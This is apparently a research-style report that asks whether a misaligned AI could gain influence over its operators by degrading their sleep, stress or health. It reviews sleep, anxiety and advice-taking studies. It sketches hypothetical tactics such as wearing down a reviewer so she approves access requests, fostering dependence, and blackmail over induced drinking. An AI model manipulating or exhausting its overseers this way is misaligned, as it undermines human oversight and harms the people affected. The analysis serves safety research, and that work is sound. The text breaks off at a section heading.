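# Whether a misaligned AI would pursue influence by degrading human physiology

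## What does it mean for an AI to gain influence through a person's body?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Research on how such a system might influence people mostly concerns the arguments, lies, flattery and threats it could use. A less studied possibility is that it could gain influence by worsening a person's physical condition through lost sleep, stress, alcohol or other drugs. This report calls this the physiological route. Informational persuasion, by contrast, changes what a person believes or does through claims and arguments, true or false, without altering the body.

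Suppose a researcher at an AI company has slept badly for a month. An AI agent she supervises requests access to a second group of servers and gives a plausible reason. She has to read the request and work out what the agent could do with the access before deciding, and she approves the request in under a minute.

Nothing in this case yet shows that anything is wrong with the agent. It may need the servers, and her bad sleep may come from a new baby. The case is an example of the physiological route only if the agent has goals that nobody intended, the wider access serves those goals, and her tiredness helps it get that access.

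People often approve requests hastily even when no AI has degraded their physiology. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, which by default asked permission before running commands or changing files. Over time, people stopped looking closely at what they approved. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But tiredness can't raise the approval rate for routine requests much further. If it matters, it matters for the few requests that a rested person would have refused. Anthropic has also made "auto mode", which lets the agent work longer without stopping to ask, the default on several of its plans. As a result, fewer small decisions reach a person,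 and those that do are presumably more important on average.

### Why operators matter

An operator is a person who runs, supervises or studies an AI system and can change or stop it. If the system is misaligned, an operator can hinder its goal or be used to advance it. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, defines misaligned agents as those that pursue goals diverging from their operators' intentions, and he says this happens frequently. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, use a somewhat stricter definition, which requires the system to act autonomously toward a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. They say a system may pick up such a goal during training and keep it, either because training doesn't select against it or because the system learns to hide it.

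Fewer restrictions would usually help an AI reach its goal, whatever that is, and at an AI company the employees control the restrictions. They can widen the system's permissions, accept its work or give it information. In the worst case, an employee could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to a server outside the company. Employees can also retrain the system or shut it down. Dassanayake and colleagues, who expect misaligned systems to attempt manipulation, stress that employees remain the final decision-makers. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic's first aim is that the models not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI. Those mechanisms rely partly on people reading things and making decisions, which they may do worse when exhausted, drunk or frightened.

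Most AI systems have no way to touch anyone. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study led from Google DeepMind, judged physical coercion to be beyond AI systems at the time, while noting that robotics could change this. A system that works only through text still affects several things that bear on a person's sleep and stress:

- its words, which can calm or alarm
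- timing, meaning when results and questions reach the people who must deal with them
- workload, since someone has to review what an agent produces
- advice, including advice about health and habits.

The last of these channels affects the body most directly. Gabriel and colleagues expect people to use assistants as counsellors and companions, and they list unhealthy diet and exercise habits among the harms that an assistant's influence could cause. None of these channels gives a system control over a person's physiology. Family, illness, caffeine, employers and many other things also affect how someone sleeps, so the size of each channel's effect is an open question.

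### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion, as Gabriel and colleagues define it, influences people by appealing to their rational faculties, for instance by giving them reasons. Coercion, such as a serious threat, leaves a person with no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) reports that philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both but disagree about what it is. A workable definition is influence that gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly refers to "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason.

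Suppose the agent gives the researcher an accurate and complete account of why it needs the servers, and she agrees. That is rational persuasion. If it threatens to reveal something about her private life unless she agrees, that is coercion. Now suppose it gives the same account, but over the past month it has helped cause her bad sleep in order to get requests like this one approved. Every sentence in the request may still be true, and she is still free to refuse, so the only difference from the first case is her condition when she reads it.

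Gaining influence through a person's body looks like manipulation, though not every account of manipulation would include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these accounts into three rough groups.

One family of accounts treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. But the researcher need not hold any false belief about the servers. Another family treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, and that leaves the person worse off for refusing. But refusing this request would not leave the researcher worse off in any particular way.

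The remaining family of accounts defines manipulation by its effect on the target's reasoning, and whether wearing someone down counts depends on the version. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, wearing someone down doesn't count, because a tired person still deliberates. Anthropic's constitution describes manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", so on a very literal reading it would miss the case. The philosopher Jason Hanna gives a looser version, in which the manipulator intentionally uses nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Wearing someone down fits that description almost exactly. It also fits Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition, on which manipulation works by deception or by "playing upon a supposed weakness", and Joseph Raz's account, on which coercion interferes with a person's options while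 manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

The physiological route is therefore mainly a form of manipulation, though one version of it leads to coercion through blackmail, as discussed below. Persuasion through information can be manipulative too. A lie about the servers, for example, would bypass the researcher's reasoning without affecting her sleep. Whether an influence respects someone's reasoning is therefore a separate question from whether it works through information or through the body.

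Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it must be intentional. Akbulut and colleagues include the word "deliberately" in theirs, while Gabriel and colleagues allow that manipulation can also result from a badly specified training objective or a design meant to keep people engaged. A chatbot that keeps people up late because its training rewarded long conversations may harm them, but that harm alone would not show that the system was pursuing influence over the people who control it.

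### What a worn-down operator could give away

An operator's worsening condition could help a misaligned system in three ways, each requiring something different of the system.

In the simplest case, the operator agrees more readily. A tired or anxious person may be less willing to argue, or may want to be done with the matter. Psychologists study a related trait called suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a questioner implies or to change an answer under pressure. This helps the AI only if it asks for something and the operator's answer shifts in its favor. Fatigue could just as well make people irritable and stubborn, or lead them to postpone decisions.

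An AI can also benefit when a person checks its work less well, even if she doesn't agree with it about anything. The researcher might review a thousand lines of the agent's code and miss the ten that matter. The system gains from her error but cannot choose which error she makes. A reviewer in poor condition will presumably miss harmless faults along with harmful ones, and she may also reject good work because she cannot follow it. How much the system gains depends on what happens when a reviewer is unsure. If work goes ahead unless somebody objects, poor checking lets more of it through, but if work stops until somebody understands it, poor checking mostly causes delay.

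Dependence and blackmail are slower. An operator who can no longer keep up may leave more and more decisions to the system that still can. Or she may start drinking and hide it from her employer, which gives her a secret that someone could use against her. Dassanayake and colleagues list becoming an indispensable source of support as one technique a system could use, and they describe an AI that blackmails an employee with compromising information. In their account, that information comes from what the employee has confided or from material found online. They do not consider a system that helped cause what it later threatens to reveal. In such a case, the drinking would supply the material for blackmail, but the system would gain influence through the threat, which makes it coercion.

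These three need different evidence, even though "she was exhausted and let it through" could describe any of them. An experiment showing that tired people miss more errors does not show that they are easier to persuade, and neither finding is strong evidence about who becomes dependent on a machine or vulnerable to a threat.

### Inducing and exploiting

Inducing a bad state such as tiredness or stress means causing it, while exploiting one means using a state that already exists. (Dassanayake and colleagues use "inducement" to mean offering a reward, such as a bribe.) Gabriel and colleagues describe exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. They give the example of a traveller dying of thirst in a desert who meets a person with plenty of water. Charging the traveller a very high price is exploitative even though the seller did not cause the thirst and the traveller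 ends up better off for buying. A closer example is an online casino whose software identifies likely gambling addicts from their betting patterns and offers them free bets just as they seem about to leave, exploiting an addiction it did not cause.

If the researcher is exhausted because her baby keeps her awake, and an AI brings her its request because she is exhausted, the AI is exploiting her state. If the AI's conduct caused or worsened her exhaustion, it has at least partly induced that state. The distinction can blur, since an AI could make an existing problem slightly worse, and with a single person it might be impossible to tell how much of the exhaustion the AI caused.

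Exploiting a person's poor physical condition and inducing it depend on different assumptions. Exploiting it requires that people in that condition are easier to influence or worse at checking a system's work, and that the system can recognise the condition. Inducing it also requires that the condition makes people vulnerable in this way, but adds the much stronger assumption that a system can damage someone's sleep or health enough to matter through words, timing, workload and advice. Good evidence about the effects of sleep loss would therefore support concern about exploiting fairly directly, but it would not show that a system could cause the sleep loss.

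Some published work comes close to describing an AI that exploits a person's existing state. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) is about how AI on devices such as smart glasses could track a wearer's location, behaviour and emotions and adjust a sales pitch in real time. In one example, the system stops talking about a car's sound system when the wearer's attention fades. The danger identified is a feedback loop in which the system tries something, observes the reaction and adapts. The system uses the person's state to choose its message, but it doesn't need to make that state worse.

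### A gap in the literature

Almost nothing has been published on the physiological route as a strategy for a misaligned AI. The clearest sign is the appendix to the paper by Dassanayake and colleagues, which sets out to list the techniques that such a system might use on employees, in order of increasing complexity. None of its 38 entries works by changing the target's bodily state. Of these, 17 are classed as persuasion, 6 as incentivisation (bribes and threats), 5 as deception and 10 as combinations. They range from logical argument and simple compliments to false memories, blackmail and spreading memes that shift an organisation's values.

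A few entries come close. "Emotional targeting" exploits emotional triggers and timing, which could include catching someone at a bad moment. "Crisis manufacturing" would probably make people lose some sleep, but it is classed as deception because it influences the target through false urgency. "Sophisticated extortion" uses credible threats of harm, which are supposed to work without the harm taking place.

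The omission lies in the paper's scheme as well as in its choice of entries. In that scheme, an AI can change a person's incentives, change their beliefs and values through argument or rhetoric, or give them false beliefs. (The paper's "manipulation" is therefore broader than the definition above, since it includes honest logical argument.) All of these change what a person has to reason about or the end they reason toward. The scheme has no obvious place for a change in how well the person can reason.

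Other frameworks have similar limits. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation as taking advantage of cognitive biases and heuristics to generate, enhance or alter messages, so it covers only messages. Gabriel and colleagues discuss physical harm, but as a result of influence. In their example, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement doesn't mention the risks of excessive exercise, and a user is injured. The injury gives the assistant no further influence over the user. These researchers may have thought influence through the body was too slow or far-fetched to include, or they may not have thought of it, so its omission isn't evidence about whether it would work.

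The nearest precedent is a philosophical argument that does not concern AI. In *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation* (2014), Michael Cholbi argued that using self-control drains a limited reserve, and that people whose reserve is low are more open to manipulation. An AI that gained influence through a person's body would likewise rely on a weakened state making the person easier to influence. The evidence that self-control runs down in this way, known as ego depletion, has held up poorly. FORRT's *Ego Depletion*, a teaching resource on whether well-known findings replicate, reports a meta-analysis in which the overall effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. An effect did survive for a few tasks, such as watching emotional videos, but FORRT cautions against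 generalising from them. Sleep loss is different from ego depletion, and researchers can impose and measure it far more directly, so Cholbi's argument could fail for willpower and still hold for a researcher after a month of poor sleep.

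## Does losing sleep make people easier to influence, or only worse at checking?

A night without sleep makes people both easier to influence and worse at checking. After 24 hours awake, they follow advice somewhat more, sign false statements much more often and miss more of what is in front of them. But an AI that affected its operators' sleep at all would more plausibly shorten it by an hour or two a night over several weeks. Researchers call this sleep restriction, as distinct from sleep deprivation, which means going without sleep altogether. The evidence that restriction harms attention is strong, but the evidence that it makes people easier to influence is much weaker.

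### Taking advice after a night awake

The most direct test is *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (Häusser, Leder and colleagues, 2016), which randomly assigned 96 students to stay awake for 24 hours or to sleep normally. The students then estimated the air distances between 30 pairs of European cities. After each estimate, a computer showed them an adviser's figure, and they gave a second estimate. They believed they had drawn two advisers at random from 100 people who had done the task before, but everyone got the same two, ranked 52nd and 7th for accuracy. The students knew these ranks and which adviser each figure came from.

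The measure of influence was the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate toward the adviser's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely, so someone who first guesses 400 km, is advised that it's 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.43 among the sleep-deprived students and 0.34 among the rested students.

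To see how this difference could affect an operator, suppose she estimates the risk of some action at 10% and the AI she supervises estimates it at 2%, a gap of 8 percentage points. With a weight of 0.34, she lowers her estimate by 2.7 points, to about 7.3%. With a weight of 0.43, she lowers it by 3.4 points, to about 6.6%. The table repeats the calculation for each adviser.

| Adviser | Weight, rested | Weight, awake 24 hours | Operator's final estimate, rested | Operator's final estimate, awake 24 hours |
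|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 0.34 | 0.43 | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| Ranked 52nd of 100 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Ranked 7th of 100 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 6.2% | 5.8% |

A whole night without sleep therefore moves her final estimate by less than one percentage point. That changes her decision only if her threshold for stopping the action lies between her rested and sleep-deprived estimates, for example at 7%. An AI that advised on hundreds of decisions would sometimes benefit from such a shift, but it could not count on it for any particular decision.

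Sleep loss also mattered less for the adviser whom people already trusted. The increase was 12 points for the middling adviser and 6 points for the highly ranked one, and the 6 points could be chance. A capable AI would presumably resemble the highly ranked adviser, since its operators would be used to its being right. They would give its estimates a lot of weight even when rested, so tiredness could add less. The adviser's ability also had a larger effect than sleep loss, since students across both groups moved 28% of the way toward the middling adviser and 50% toward the better one.

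There are two reasons to be cautious about this. The study was small, so the true increase for the better adviser could be as large as 14 points. Also, an operator who studies a system because she suspects it is misaligned may not trust its advice, particularly about its own safety. Her case would be closer to that of the middling adviser, where sleep loss had a clear effect.

The tired students were also not clearly wrong to give advice more weight. Their first estimates were off by 52% on average, against 46% for the rested students (a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance), so they had some reason to rely on other people. With the better adviser they improved by 27 points, against 20 for the rested group, and both groups ended up with errors of about 23%. Giving more weight to the middling adviser brought them no measurable benefit. Neither adviser had a stake in the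 answer, though. Relying more on an adviser who is usually accurate but deliberately misleads on a few questions would help most of the time and fail on those few.

Häusser and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Tired people may notice that they are doing badly and deliberately rely on advice, or sleep loss may reduce their self-control and with it their resistance to other people. The experiment can't separate the two because it measured neither confidence nor self-control. The self-control explanation relies on the idea of exhausted resources, as does the theory of ego depletion, which has held up poorly. The difference matters because an operator who knows she needs help can ask a colleague instead of the AI, while one whose resistance has dropped may go along with whoever makes a request.

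### Signing a false statement

Advice-taking is a mild form of influence, since the adviser doesn't ask for anything. *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) tested direct pressure. The researchers repeatedly warned 88 students never to press the Escape key on a laboratory computer because it could destroy study data. About a week after the first visit, half slept for eight hours in the laboratory and half stayed awake there all night. In the morning, the researchers showed each student a written account of their visits, which falsely claimed that they had pressed the key, and asked them to confirm it by typing their name.

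After one request, 22 of the 44 sleep-deprived students (50%) had signed, against 8 of the 44 rested ones (18%). After those who refused saw the statement again and heard the same request, the totals rose to 30 (68%) and 17 (39%). The paper's headline figure is that the odds of signing after one request were 4.5 times as high without sleep. Odds exaggerate the difference when an outcome is common, and the sleep-deprived students were 2.75 times as likely to sign the first time.

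Nearly all of the difference between sleep-deprived and rested students arose at the first request. Asking again worked on some students in both groups. Of those who had refused once, 8 of 22 sleep-deprived students (36%) and 9 of 36 rested ones (25%) then gave in, a difference that could easily be chance with numbers this small.

This effect is much larger than the one on advice, and inattentive reading doesn't seem to explain it. Only two students failed a test of whether they were reading and understanding the materials, and excluding them didn't change the result. Mood did not differ between those who signed and those who refused. Sleep loss raised the rate of signing most among students who had given quick, wrong answers to puzzles at the first visit, which the researchers used to measure a tendency to jump to conclusions. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the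 bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The quick answer for the ball is ten cents, but the right answer is five.

Like the students, an operator reviewing an access request can finish fastest by saying yes. But the students did not know what signing would lead to, and many may have been unsure whether they had touched a key a week earlier. An operator has some idea of what could go wrong, and refusing bad requests is part of her job. False confessions in real criminal cases often follow very long interrogations, which involve far more than lost sleep.

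There has been little follow-up work. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, still call the experimental evidence on false confessions "preliminary" and cite only one other experiment in support. That experiment varied the time of day instead of the amount of sleep. Morning people admitted to more wrongdoing at night and evening people to more in the morning, which suggests that a low point in one's daily rhythm is enough to have some effect.

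In *Sleep and interrogation*, however, Krizan, Miller and Meissner (2021) found that people who had slept less gave fewer details about crimes they had actually committed. The 143 participants either kept their normal hours or cut their sleep by up to four hours a night for two nights before being interviewed. Both groups admitted to similar offences, but the short sleepers' reports suggested that they were less motivated to remember. An operator's tiredness might help an AI that wanted her signature, but it would probably hinder one that wanted her to explain how the company's security works.

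### Leading questions and false details

Psychologists measure suggestibility by asking people leading questions about a story, then telling them that some of their answers were wrong. Krizan and colleagues, who reviewed this work, report that after about two days without sleep, people are more vulnerable to leading questions and more likely to change an answer when someone contradicts it. The psychologist Mark Blagrove ran some of the main experiments. Two days without sleep is severe deprivation, and coworkers would probably notice it.

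Milder sleep loss has a weaker effect on a related test. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016), 58 young adults saw photographs of a car break-in and a robbery. Forty minutes later, they read descriptions of the same events containing 24 false details. They then answered multiple-choice questions about the photographs, and the researchers counted how often they chose the false detail from the text.

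Participants who had been awake all night chose it more often than rested ones, with an effect size of 0.99. (This kind of effect size is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) For participants who had spent only five hours in bed on each of seven nights, the effect size was 0.53, but with groups of 20, a difference that size could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 54 adolescents, a week of five-hour nights had an effect size of 0.58, which was just statistically significant.

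These people may have been more suggestible, or they may simply have paid less attention. Lo and colleagues measured attention separately, with a test in which people press a button as soon as a counter starts running. After they adjusted for performance on that test, the effect of a full night awake in adults remained significant, but the effect of restricted sleep in adolescents did not. This is some evidence that a night without sleep makes people more open to false information apart from its effect on attention, while a week of short nights does so at least partly by making attention worse. On a stricter measure, which counted only people who also claimed to have seen the false detail in the photographs, sleep made no reliable difference in either experiment.

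Other studies suggest that sleep can make people more vulnerable to misinformation, depending on whether they sleep before or after receiving it. *The Complex Interaction Between Sleep-Related Information, Misinformation, and Sleep Health* (Bragazzi and Garbarino, 2024) describes an experiment by Calvillo and colleagues in which 177 people watched two events, received misleading information about them and later took a memory test. The misinformation had more effect on people who had slept before the test. In another experiment, by Day and Fenn, sleep increased false memories of a filmed burglary when people slept after receiving false details about it, but reduced them when people slept beforehand.

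A likely explanation is that sleep strengthens whatever is already in memory, including mistakes. These experiments tested what happens to misinformation overnight, so they do not contradict the finding that tired people take in more of it at first. But they mean that rest protects people less than one might expect. An operator who reads a false account of an incident in the evening and then sleeps well may believe it more strongly the next day.

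### What happens to checking

Sleep loss has larger and far better documented effects on attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Short-Term Sleep Deprivation on Cognitive Variables* (Lim and Dinges, 2010) combined studies of people who had gone up to 48 hours without sleep. The largest effect, 0.78, was on lapses in simple attention, when a person fails to respond in time to an obvious signal. The smallest, about 0.13, was on reasoning accuracy and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

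A similar pattern appears when people lose less sleep. Wüst and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of one night of sleep restriction on sleepiness and cognitive function*, pooled 44 studies of a single night cut to between two and six hours. People felt sleepier and were less alert. Performance on more complex tasks may be unaffected after one such night, though the European Sleep Research Society's summary cautions that fewer studies have tested this. *Effects of Partial and Acute Total Sleep Deprivation on Performance*, which compared repeated short nights with a night of no sleep, found that both harmed sustained attention more than working memory or the control of thought.

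This matters for oversight because operators do different kinds of work. Reviewing a long run of approval requests, nearly all harmless, to catch the rare bad one is close to a laboratory attention test, where tiredness does the most damage. Working out whether an agent's argument for wider access makes sense is closer to a reasoning test, where a single bad night seems to do less. So a tired operator might still judge a suspicious request correctly if she noticed that it was suspicious.

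Sleep loss also makes it harder to hold back from acting. Researchers measure this with tasks in which people respond quickly to most signals but must not respond to a few. *A meta analytic investigation of the effect of sleep deprivation* reports a moderate loss of this control across 712 healthy people. Such a loss could plausibly lead someone who has just approved thirty requests to approve the next one before reading it.

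Losing sleep also impairs memory. In *Sleep Deprivation and Memory*, a pair of meta-analyses, losing sleep before learning something reduced later memory of it by 0.62 standard deviations, and losing sleep afterwards reduced it by 0.28. An operator who was exhausted when an agent explained its plan on Monday may be less able to notice on Friday that the agent did something else.

There is also some evidence that tired people judge by different information. In *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences*, people choosing between possible gains used as much information after a night awake as before, but they relied less on information that identifies the best option and more on information that identifies an acceptable one. In *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue*, sleep-deprived people skipped instructions and were less willing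 to buy an unattractive refrigerator that had a good review. By analogy, a sleep-deprived reviewer might give too much credit to neatly laid-out code. However, neither study tested code review, and in the second, how tired people felt did not predict whether they skipped the instructions or turned down the refrigerator.

### Weeks of short nights

The best-known experiment on restricted sleep is a 2003 study by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues. According to soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, the researchers randomly assigned 35 of 48 healthy adults to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights in a row. For comparison, the other 13 went without sleep for up to three nights.

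The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. In the other two groups, attention and working memory got steadily worse, and by the end of the two weeks the six-hour group was doing about as badly as people who had missed one full night of sleep. The experiment's most quoted result is that six hours or less can be as harmful as two nights without sleep, but soon.works points out that two nights is the upper limit, not the result for six hours. It also notes that the people who went without sleep were in a separate, non-randomised part of the study, so the comparison is only a benchmark.

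Six hours in bed is ordinary for a busy person, so this is the most worrying result in the literature for the physiological route. On that schedule, an operator's attention can become as poor as if she had been kept up all night.

Even if two weeks of six-hour nights impair attention as much as one lost night, nobody has shown that they also raise the weight of advice from 0.34 to 0.43 or make people far more likely to sign things. The false-memory experiment gives a reason to doubt it. Its sleep-restricted adults had about as many lapses of attention as those who had been awake all night, but the effect on their acceptance of false details was only about half as large.

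The effect also depends on how much sleep is lost. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, people sleeping five hours a night and people sleeping six and a half got worse at the same rate in the first week. In the second week, the five-hour group accumulated lapses more than two and a half times as fast as in the first, while the other group's rate did not rise significantly. An AI that cut someone's sleep by half an hour a night would probably get a much smaller effect than one that cut it by two or three hours, but the larger cut would be much harder to bring about.

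Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues found in *Neurobehavioral dynamics* that after five nights of four hours in bed, one night of ten hours did not fully restore attention, and people still felt sleepier and more fatigued than at the start. One long sleep at the weekend might therefore not be enough for an operator to recover from a week of very short nights.

Sleep loss also affects some people much more than others, and *Systematic interindividual differences in neurobehavioral impairment from sleep loss* (Van Dongen, Baynard and colleagues, 2004) found that these differences are stable, like a trait. Short nights that badly impaired some operators would barely affect others. If several people have to approve an important action, the least affected one may be enough to stop it.

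*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 review, reports that people who slept five to six hours a night for a week cheated more. A reviewer that short of sleep might be more willing to sign off on work she had not read. The review found few studies of ethical decisions, so this is a weak basis for prediction.

### Whether people notice

It matters a lot whether tired people can tell that they are impaired. An operator who knows she is impaired can postpone a decision or ask someone else to check it, but one who doesn't know has no reason to do either.

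The two-week experiment suggests that people on restricted sleep mostly cannot tell how impaired they are. Participants rated themselves sleepier after the first short nights, but their ratings hardly changed after that, while their performance kept falling. By the end, those on four hours did not rate themselves as clearly sleepier than those on six, though they were performing worse. *Total sleep time, sleep efficiency, and next day subjective sleepiness* describes much the same pattern in several other restriction studies, where sleepiness rose clearly after the first short night and modestly afterwards. Krizan and Curran also conclude that people have limited insight into their own impairment, citing research on gambling in which people did not adjust their confidence as they became tired.

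Häusser and colleagues cite two studies that found the reverse. People's confidence in their answers fell along with their performance, which suggests that they could still judge how well they were doing. Findings also differ somewhat on sleepiness under sleep restriction. In an earlier experiment with a week of short nights, Dinges, Pack and Williams found that daytime sleepiness kept increasing instead of leveling off.

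Part of the conflict probably comes from measuring different things. A person could be right about how confident to be in a particular answer but wrong about how sleepy they are, or the reverse. Dinges and his co-authors also relied partly on a test of how quickly people fall asleep when given the chance, which can show a growing need for sleep that people do not feel. A night without any sleep is hard to overlook, but after ten short nights a person may have forgotten what being rested is like. The evidence for poor awareness is not conclusive, but it seems more relevant to the gradual sleep restriction that an AI might plausibly contribute to.

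In the false-confession experiment, students who rated their sleepiness at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale had 4.5 times the odds of signing, whichever group they were in. So after a night awake, one question about sleepiness could identify many of those at risk. The same question might miss an operator who has had two weeks of six-hour nights, because they might sincerely answer 4.

### Who has been tested, and on what

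Most participants in the influence experiments were students, and many were around 20. They had little reason to resist, because getting a flight distance wrong had no consequences and no one in the confession study knew of any penalty for signing. Operators are older on average, have relevant training and may lose their jobs over a bad decision. Those differences could make them more resistant, but expertise may not protect against tiredness. *The impact of alertness vs. fatigue on interrogators*, which is about working investigators, cites survey research in which police officers with sleep problems reported more serious administrative errors than their colleagues.

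The same officers reported more uncontrolled anger toward suspects. Häusser and colleagues discuss earlier research that found angry people take less advice, so tiredness that makes people irritable could also make them harder for an AI to influence.

Most studies in the field use total sleep deprivation. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation* gives a practical reason for this, since total deprivation produces large effects in less time than restriction does. This limits the evidence on influence much more than the evidence on attention, which also includes good restriction studies. The advice experiment and the false-confession experiment both used one night without sleep, and nobody appears to have repeated either with weeks of short nights.

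There also seems to be no published experiment in which an AI tried to persuade sleep-deprived or sleep-restricted people. In the distance experiment, participants saw each adviser's number as a line of text, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Häusser and his co-authors expect that more directive advice, or an adviser in the same room, would have a stronger effect on tired people. An AI assistant can be more directive, but it persuades largely by giving reasons, which a tired person may follow less well. It is therefore unclear whether the difference between tired and rested people would grow or shrink.

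## Do stress, alcohol and other drugs make people easier to influence?

Stress, alcohol and other drugs sometimes make people easier to influence, but they can also make them harder to influence. In experiments, anxious people followed advice more than calm people did, and angry people followed it less. People whose hormone levels confirmed they were stressed weighed other people's choices about as heavily as unstressed people did. Experiments on alcohol are just as inconsistent. Stress and intoxication, like lost sleep, more reliably make people worse at checking things. Alcohol and other drugs can also leave a person with an addiction or a secret that someone could exploit.

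### Anger, gratitude and anxiety

The main experiments on emotion and advice measure the weight of advice, as did the study of students kept awake all night. In *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (Gino and Schweitzer, 2008), 109 students estimated the weights of three strangers from photographs. Each student then watched one of three short film clips and did a writing task. One clip showed people treating a man unfairly, another showed a man's coworkers doing him an unexpected favour, and a neutral one showed fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Afterwards, the students saw estimates supposedly from another participant and estimated the weights again.

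The angry students gave the advice a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.27 for the neutral group and 0.55 for the grateful one. A second experiment with 107 people had nearly the same result. Anger lowered advice taking by slightly more than half a standard deviation, and gratitude raised it by about twice as much. The clips had nothing to do with the estimates or the adviser. Differences in trust seem to explain most of the effect, since angry participants trusted the adviser less despite knowing almost nothing about this person.

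Anxiety, by contrast, seems to make people rely more on advice. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments on anxiety, and Brooks's dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), describes them in detail. In one, students watched either a mountain-climbing accident or the fish, then chose whether to see advice. Of the anxious students, 90% asked for it, compared with 72% of the others. Among those who asked, the anxious students also gave the advice more weight. In another experiment, 122 people wrote about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings, then guessed how much money was in jars of coins. The anxious group again relied more on advice. In both experiments, the two groups differed by roughly 0.7 standard deviations in how much weight they gave the advice.

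| State | Weight of advice, comparison group | Weight of advice, people in this state | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake 24 hours | 0.34 | 0.43 | Häusser and colleagues |
| Anxious, after a film clip | 0.39 | 0.55 | Brooks |
| Anxious, after a writing task | 0.36 | 0.61 | Brooks |
| Angry, first experiment | 0.27 | 0.17 | Gino and Schweitzer |
| Angry, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.18 | Gino and Schweitzer |
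| Grateful, first experiment | 0.27 | 0.55 | Gino and Schweitzer |
| Grateful, second experiment | 0.26 | 0.52 | Gino and Schweitzer |

The operator in the earlier example puts a risk at 10%, and her AI puts it at 2%. With the film-clip figures, her final estimate would be 6.9% if calm and 5.6% if anxious. With the figures from the first anger experiment, it would be 7.8% if calm and 8.6% if angry. So an AI that upset her could gain influence by making her anxious or lose it by making her angry. Gratitude had the largest effect in the table, and an AI can earn it by being useful, without harming anyone.

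One of the anxiety experiments is more worrying for oversight because it suggests that anxious people are worse at telling good advice from bad. Brooks describes 103 adults rating other people's estimates of the money in the jars, some sensible and some much too high. On a seven-point scale, calm people gave the sensible estimates 5.4 and the bad ones 3.9. Anxious people gave them 5.6 and 5.3, a difference that could be due to chance. According to Brooks, anxious people also failed to distinguish between advisers with and without a conflict of interest, which an AI would have if it recommended giving itself wider permissions.

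In these experiments, anxiety made people more likely to agree and worse at checking, apparently through different mechanisms. People who wrote about an anxious time were slower at naming the colour of a word's letters when the word named a different colour, which suggests that they were processing information less well. But lower confidence in their own judgment, rather than this slowing, explained why they took more advice.

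### How far to trust these results

These findings depend heavily on the work of Francesca Gino, which is in dispute. According to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025), Harvard revoked her tenure and ended her employment after allegations of academic misconduct and fraud. She sued the university. Uri Simonsohn is one of the behavioural scientists behind Data Colada, the blog that first raised concerns about her work. He wrote in *Metadata Falsificada* (July 2026) that a trial was scheduled for December 2026 if the case got that far.

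Many Co-Authors, a project in which Gino's co-authors report where the data for each of their joint studies came from, covers both papers. For the 2008 paper, Maurice Schweitzer answered that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had the raw data and that he doesn't have what he would need to reproduce the results. For the eight anxiety experiments, the project lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for five and "don't know" for the other three. The project hasn't vetted any of these answers.

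None of this shows that either paper is wrong. The dissertation also has a smaller problem in one anxiety experiment, where anxious participants are less confident according to the text but more confident according to the printed averages, which may be a simple slip. Still, the table's figures for anger, gratitude and anxiety should carry less weight than the figure for sleep loss, and anyone relying on them should want an independent replication.

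### What measured stress does

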